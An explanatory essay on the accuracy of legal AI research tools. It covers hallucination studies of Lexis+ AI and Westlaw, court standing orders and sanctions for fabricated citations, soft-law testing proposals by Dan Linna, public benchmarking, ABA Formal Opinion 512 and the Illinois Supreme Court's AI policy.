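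The study supports the second half of Linna's comment. Magesh and colleagues compared the documents each tool retrieved with the answer it wrote, and identified the likely causes of its errors. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. The main problem with Westlaw's tool, contributing to 61% of its hallucinations, was faulty reasoning about documents that often seemed relevant. A lawyer who knew this would have searched for missing cases after using Lexis+ AI and reread the cited cases after using Westlaw.

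Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, which made the error easy to miss. The researchers suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, a safety feature was removing the citation a reader would need to catch the error.

### Laziness or a bad process

Linna draws a comparison with Toyota's assembly line and treats a hallucinated citation as a defect in the process, not just as lazy lawyering. Telling lawyers they should have "checked it five times" doesn't give them a process that produces good work. He said better interface design was already helping people avoid errors.

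Linna cited a California study to show that filings had errors before AI. The study is probably LLRX's *Judging Lawyers* (2018), by Itai Gurari of Judicata. The company ran nearly 500 briefs from California's 20 largest law firms through Clerk, its grading software. Nearly every brief contained misspelled case names, wrong page numbers or misquotations, and eight of the firms misspelled the judge's name. Gurari thought about a third of the misquotations were deliberate.

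Judicata was selling the software. The article also doesn't give the number of errors per citation, so nobody can compare its results directly with the hallucination rates of AI tools. The errors range from misspelled names, which are embarrassing, to false quotations, which can mislead a court whoever wrote them. Still, if the biggest firms in California routinely misquoted cases, the usual instruction to check your work was not preventing errors even when people wrote the briefs.

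A better process takes more time, however. Magesh and colleagues describe a choice between verifying every statement and citation by hand, which uses up much of the time the tool saved, and relying on answers of unknown quality. Linna's approach works best if software can do some of the checking.

### Court orders on AI

Many judges have responded to fake citations with standing orders, which set rules for everyone who files in a judge's court. Judge Brantley Starr of Texas issued the first one on AI in 2023. By November 2025 hundreds of state and federal judges had issued orders or other guidance, according to National Law Review's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). Most of the early federal orders allowed AI if the filer disclosed it and certified that the content was accurate, but some banned it, as Law360 reported in 2024.

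Judge Peter Kang of California told Law360 that he used his order to educate lawyers, who kept trying to avoid sanctions by saying they hadn't known AI could invent cases. He also hoped to promote public trust in the courts. Judge Gene Pratter of Pennsylvania wanted lawyers to put "their own skin in the game". According to Ropes & Gray's *Judges Guide Attorneys on AI Pitfalls With Standing Orders* (2023), Judge Vaden worried that people would type confidential information into a chatbot, and required them to certify that they had not disclosed any to unauthorized parties.

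Linna objects to bans on AI because, he told Law360, they take a valuable resource away from people who can't afford a lawyer and don't qualify for legal aid. He also said it was unclear whether the bans covered legal aid organizations' own AI tools. He would like judges to check these litigants' citations with the research software courts already have, and courts to build AI tools that guide people through the procedural rules.

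Linna argues that disclosure orders don't work. When he trains judges in Illinois and elsewhere, he asks whether they think the people who file hallucinated cases are reading their standing orders. "I don't think so," he said on the podcast. He would rather judges used software that quickly shows whether the cases in a brief are good ones.

Linna offers no evidence for this claim. A researcher could test it by comparing how often false citations are filed with judges who have such orders and with judges who don't. Citation-checking software also doesn't address Vaden's concern, because it can't detect whether a lawyer has pasted a client's secrets into a chatbot. Other critics think the orders do have an effect, but an undesirable one. Maura Grossman, whose research helped establish technology-assisted review (TAR), told Law360 that lawyers might avoid AI altogether to escape the requirements,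 such as saving every prompt.

Some courts have decided they don't need new rules. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dropped a proposal to make lawyers certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. In an order on the Northern District of Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page, one federal judge simply tells people who use AI to follow existing filing rules.

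### A real case with a false quotation

The Sixth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Farris* on 3 April 2026 is a good test of Linna's view. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, was appealing a client's prison sentence. A member of his staff loaded trial court documents into CoCounsel, which drafted the brief, and Howe then spent six hours working on the draft. The judges became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found that the brief included three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources and misrepresented the holdings of two real cases.

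Howe had practiced for 40 years and had no disciplinary record. It is hard to call six hours of work lazy, but nobody properly compared the quotations with the sources during that time. That fits Linna's account, and the judges ordered Howe to explain what process he had used to check the citations. They also cited the Stanford-led study as a warning that even tools from trusted companies can produce errors.

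But the court did not treat a bad process as an excuse. It refused to pay Howe for the appeal, replaced him and referred him for possible discipline. This can still fit the Toyota comparison, because Toyota praises workers for catching a defect before the car leaves the factory, and the judges found this error after it had reached the court. A law firm that followed Toyota's example would praise a junior lawyer who delays a filing because of a doubtful quotation.

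The case also shows the limits of the software Linna recommends to judges. All the authorities in Howe's brief were genuine, so a program that only looked for fake or overruled cases would probably have passed them. Catching the false quotations would have required a program that compares quotations with the original text, as Judicata's software already did in 2018. The misrepresented holdings are harder to catch because a person or a much better tool has to read the case and work out what the court decided.

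Other courts have dealt with less sympathetic lawyers. In February the Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered one to pay $2,500 after she failed to verify an AI-drafted brief and was not forthcoming when the judges asked about it. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal judge found that Rudy Renfer, a former government lawyer, had knowingly submitted a brief with fabricated quotations, and held him responsible "regardless of how they came to appear in the brief." Reminding Renfer to check his citations would not have helped if he already knew the quotations were false. A rule requiring a second person to check every quotation before filing might have stopped him.

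## Who should do the testing and what could make it happen

A law firm can require its lawyers to check every quotation, but it can't easily find out how often a research tool gets quotations wrong. Someone has to run that test, and vendors need a reason to cooperate. In the 2020 workshop draft and the 2021 article that followed, Linna proposed doing this through soft law, meaning standards, guidelines and certifications that set expectations but governments do not directly enforce. The article came out of a project funded by the Charles Koch Foundation and run by Arizona State University, according to Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021), who edited the journal issue.

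### Duties that lawyers already have

Linna begins with the "pacing problem", which is that legislation lags behind technology. Legislators don't know how AI will develop, and they worry about driving businesses elsewhere. Because AI affects so many industries, it isn't obvious who should regulate it. Soft law can be written and revised faster than legislation, and it can apply across state borders. Linna admits that companies can sign up to soft-law principles and carry on as before, and that the wording is often so vague that nobody can tell who is complying.

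Lawyers are a special case because they already owe enforceable duties to their clients. The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organization, publishes Model Rules of conduct. It has no power to regulate lawyers itself, but most states adopt the rules with few changes and can discipline lawyers who break them. Linna wants testing standards to spell out what these broad duties require when a lawyer uses AI. The main ones are:

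- **Competence (Rule 1.1):** Since 2012 a comment to this rule has told lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology, and 39 jurisdictions had adopted it by June 2021. Linna found little guidance on what it means for AI. The closest he came was a 2009 ruling in which Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck criticized lawyers for "designing keyword searches in the dark" and told them to test their searches.
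- **Supervision (Rules 5.1 and 5.3):** Senior lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that colleagues and outside helpers meet professional standards. Linna reads this as covering help from AI.
- **Communication (Rule 1.4):** Lawyers must consult clients about how they will do the work. Some commentators want lawyers to get informed consent before using AI at all. Linna thinks this goes too far for a tool that tests have shown to be reliable, since nobody asks a client's permission to use a spell checker.
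- **Fees (Rule 1.5):** A client could argue that a lawyer who ignored a faster and better tool charged an unreasonable fee.

A lawyer can make a mistake under these rules by using a bad tool or by refusing a good one, and it is hard to tell good tools from bad ones without test results.

Suppose a bar association endorses a guideline that firms should test a contract tool on a sample of contracts, and record its recall and precision, before relying on it. A firm that follows the guideline can point to its results if a disciplinary board asks about the tool. Other firms would have to explain why they didn't follow it, so they start asking vendors for test results, and vendors without any lose sales. Linna expects that courts and disciplinary boards would come to cite such guidelines in their decisions. In the best case, states would eventually turn this soft law into binding rules of conduct.

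Malpractice suits could add pressure to test AI tools, but courts compare a lawyer with the skill that lawyers commonly have. If hardly any lawyers test their tools, a lawyer who doesn't test meets that standard. Linna hopes that guidelines would raise the standard, but something else probably has to get the first firms testing.

### Who would apply the pressure

Linna reviews a long list of people and organizations that could run tests or insist on them. These are the most important:

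| Who | What they would do | What gives them leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Academics and nonprofit groups | Test tools, write checklists and training materials, and publish which firms and vendors disclose their results | Publicity, and lawyers' worry about breaching their duties |
| Corporate clients | Require their law firms and vendors to meet testing standards | They pay the bills, and already tell firms who may work on a matter and where to store data |
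| Legal aid funders | Make testing a condition of grants | The money. The Legal Services Corporation, the largest US funder of civil legal aid, already assesses programs on effectiveness |
| Malpractice insurers | Require risk controls, or give discounts to firms that follow the standards | Firms want affordable cover |
| Certifiers | Audit organizations and products, and let those that pass use a "Safe AI" label | Buyers' trust in the label |
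| Bar associations | Adopt standards and work them into the Model Rules | Professional discipline, which can end a career |

Corporate clients have the most direct leverage because they can change a contract without waiting for the profession to agree. But a company that buys merger advice has no reason to test a chatbot for tenants, so legal aid funders would have to cover that testing. Publicity may be the weakest source of pressure. Linna compares it to publishing hospitals' performance data, which healthcare experts believe improves care, but he concedes that no definitive finding supports that belief.

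Bar associations have the harshest penalties, but Linna doubted they would act with any urgency. He also warned that they might use AI standards to protect lawyers from competition, and said others should watch for this. For example, a bar association could demand, in the name of consumer protection, that even a free chatbot for tenants perform as well as an experienced lawyer.

Linna had already seen an attempt to write AI guidelines stall at the ABA. In August 2019 its House of Delegates, which sets ABA policy, passed Resolution 112, urging courts and lawyers to address the ethical and legal issues that AI raises. The accompanying report called for a working group to draft guidelines and perhaps a model standard. Linna joined the group, which proposed that lawyers and courts should investigate whether an AI tool is fit for its purpose and require evaluations from the people who operate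 it. People outside the group decided not to put the proposal to the House of Delegates and asked for a white paper instead. By December 2021 there was still no white paper. Linna doesn't say who made the decision or why, so the delay isn't enough to show that the ABA was protecting lawyers' business.

Linna also reports recommendations from the IEEE, whose criteria for good measures he adopts. The IEEE wanted governments to fund regular benchmarking exercises and help create test data. It also wanted developers to take part in those exercises or validate their systems separately, and to describe the results in language non-experts can follow. Linna approves of all this, but his own contribution is mostly about enforcement, and he doesn't work out what a public testing program would cost or who would run it.

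In 2023, after ChatGPT had reached lawyers, Linna said in McCormick School of Engineering's *As Technology like ChatGPT Evolves, Considering the Implications for Northwestern* that lawyers need to understand AI tools well enough to ask developers "how AI systems have been validated and how they will fail". That November, he told Illinois legislators that organizations must be accountable for the AI they design, develop or deploy, which includes testing it for accuracy and bias. His testimony goes further than the soft-law articles because it puts the duty on developers as well as on the lawyers who use their products, but he didn't say who should check the tests.

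### Public benchmarks, vendors' tests and librarians

Daniel Ho, who worked on the Stanford-led study, gives a more developed answer to that question in *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote. He and his co-authors argue that law needs public benchmarks. They find that the possible testers with money and access to the products have conflicts of interest, while the ones people might trust lack the money or the expertise.

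Vendors have the clearest conflict of interest. A company can choose tasks that suit its product and report an average that hides the product's weaknesses. The legal AI company Harvey built its own benchmark, BigLaw Bench, and claimed 74% "human-level output", while its competitor Paxton AI reported 94.7% accuracy. LawNext reported that law librarians on a 2025 conference panel called these studies "scorecards" that the vendors had made for themselves. Guha and colleagues write that one dataset Paxton used, which asks whether one case explicitly overruled another, is so easy that even simple word-counting models score almost perfectly.

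Vendors' figures can still be useful if the vendor publishes the test. The Stanford-led study found a 33% hallucination rate for Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters responded that its internal tests had found an error rate of about 10%. The company may have asked more ordinary questions, which would be a fair way to test a research tool, but outsiders can't tell because it didn't explain how it built the test.

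Academics don't have a product to sell, though two of the paper's authors disclose past or present work for AI companies. Access is a bigger problem for academics, because vendors sell most legal AI tools only to institutions, and Thomson Reuters initially refused the Stanford-led team the product it wanted. Academics also get little credit for repeating a test on next year's version of a product, because journals prefer new work.

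Law firm librarians have an advantage in testing these tools because their firms already subscribe to them. Three librarians in Southern California gave the same questions to Lexis Protégé, Westlaw Precision and vLex, and found that performance varied significantly. The companies behind these products are the same three that were missing from Vals AI's published results on legal research. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a vendor can't entirely avoid having its product tested once it has customers.

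A subscription doesn't show how a product works, however. LLRX's *Evaluating Generative AI for Legal Research*, in which a group of law librarians proposed a shared benchmark in 2024, points out that users often can't tell which sources a tool has searched. The librarians planned to sort research into types of task, from looking up a statute to synthesizing a rule from several cases, and to write questions and scoring guides that others could reuse. This would spread the workload, which is a serious obstacle for librarians with full-time jobs. One panelist's firm, O'Melveny & Myers, created a billing code so that its lawyers could record the time they spent evaluating AI tools.

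Testing is expensive for everyone because lawyers usually have to read the answers, and the law differs from place to place. Guha and colleagues give the example of eviction, where the right answer may depend on the county and the year. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so even ten questions for each would mean over 30,000 answers to write and keep up to date.

Client confidentiality makes realistic tests even harder. The best test material is real legal work, but law firms can't hand over privileged documents, and vendors often can't see what their customers do with a tool. A law firm could test tools on its own files, but it competes with other firms, so it has a reason to keep the results to itself. Academics and librarians can avoid the confidentiality problem by inventing questions, but these may be tidier than the ones lawyers ask. The librarians' panel recommended prompts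 that a first-year associate might write.

Testers also have to keep some of their own material secret. If they publish the questions, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and the scores stop meaning much. But academic journals usually expect researchers to publish their benchmarks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has evaluated facial recognition software periodically since 1994, and it keeps its test data for those evaluations private.

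With enough money, Guha and colleagues would copy NIST's approach. With about a tenth as much, they would set up a consortium of developers, law firms, academics and public bodies, citing the TREC tests of electronic discovery as one model. With a tenth of that, they would give small grants for testing tools that the public uses. This last option seems the best place to start even if more money is available, because members of the public, such as tenants, can't pay for their own tests as large firms can.

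None of this solves the access problem unless vendors have to take part. In 2024 Ho said that law firms should use their purchasing power to demand public benchmarking, according to Lerner, a columnist for Law360, which LexisNexis owns. Sean Harrington of the University of Oklahoma predicted on the librarians' panel that the pressure would have to come from firms as big as Kirkland & Ellis. Linna would start with the companies that hire those firms. The proposals are compatible, since a bank could require its law firms to use only research tools with published test results, and the firms could put the same condition in their contracts with vendors.

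### What has happened since

The ABA issued guidance on generative AI in July 2024, almost five years after Resolution 112. Its Formal Opinion 512 applies many of the rules Linna had discussed. Firms should have clear policies on AI, train their staff and monitor compliance, according to LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024). A lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering information into a drafting tool may charge for that time and for the time spent reviewing the draft.

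The opinion comes closest to Linna's position in an example about contracts. A lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts may not need to check every summary by hand if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set and found it accurate. The ABA doesn't require this test, but the prospect of less checking gives lawyers a reason to do it.

An article in the National Law Review objects that the ABA's example leaves out how risky the matter is, what a missed clause would cost and whether the sample is representative. Sample size matters too. Suppose a lawyer has 500 contracts, checks the summaries of 20 chosen at random and finds no mistakes. Even if the tool had got one in seven of the 500 summaries wrong (about 70), there would be about a 4% chance of finding no mistakes in the sample. To be similarly confident that the error rate is below 1%, the lawyer would have to check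 nearly half the contracts. The kind of testing standard Linna wants would give lawyers these numbers, which the ABA's example lacks.

Linna was a member of the Illinois state task force on AI whose recommendations led to the Illinois Supreme Court's AI policy, according to the Illinois Bar Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2025). The court announced the policy on 18 December 2024, according to Illinois Courts' *Illinois Supreme Court Announces Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and it took effect two weeks later. 2Civility's *Illinois Supreme Court Releases Policy on AI in State Courts* reports that the policy authorizes AI use that complies with legal and ethical standards and says that courts should not require lawyers to disclose that use in pleadings. Judges and lawyers remain fully accountable for their work under the policy.

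The policy is close to Linna's views, since he had criticized judges' certification requirements for AI in his 2023 testimony, before the task force existed. But when the two co-chairs discussed their reasoning with the Illinois Bar Journal, they didn't attribute any part of the policy to him. The policy sets no testing standard. Under it, the existing rules of conduct "apply fully" to AI, so lawyers keep the same broad duties that Linna wanted to make more specific.

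Insurers have responded to AI, but not in the way he hoped. Harroff's *AI Legal Malpractice?* reports that concerns about AI are beginning to come up in law firms' talks with malpractice insurers. The ABA Journal reports that some malpractice policies don't explicitly cover AI-related claims, and that insurers in other lines, such as property, cap or exclude such claims to limit their losses. An exclusion protects the insurer even if nobody tests the tools. A discount for firms that use tested tools would give firms a reason to ask for test results, but insurers can't price that discount without reliable error rates.

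Buyers at least have the kind of toolkit Linna proposed. In 2026 a group called Legal Benchmarks released a free framework for evaluating legal AI vendors. National Magazine's *A New Playbook for Legal AI*, by a member of the project's steering committee, says 63% of legal teams evaluate these tools without involving IT or security staff. Because the framework is voluntary, it may mostly help buyers who are already careful.

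The soft-law route has a larger gap, because the Model Rules bind only lawyers. If a tenant asks ChatGPT about an eviction notice, no lawyer is involved whose duty of competence could require testing the tool. In England and Wales, the Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal profession's regulators, commissioned a review of existing standards for AI legal tools that consumers use directly, *Existing Standards for AI-Powered Business-to-Consumer Lawtech* (2026).

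In his 2023 testimony, Linna proposed that Illinois narrow its rules against practicing law without a license, which obstruct legal software, and have new providers register and accept oversight instead. A regulator could also make test results a condition of registration, though he didn't mention this. That condition would apply to companies that no bar association can discipline.
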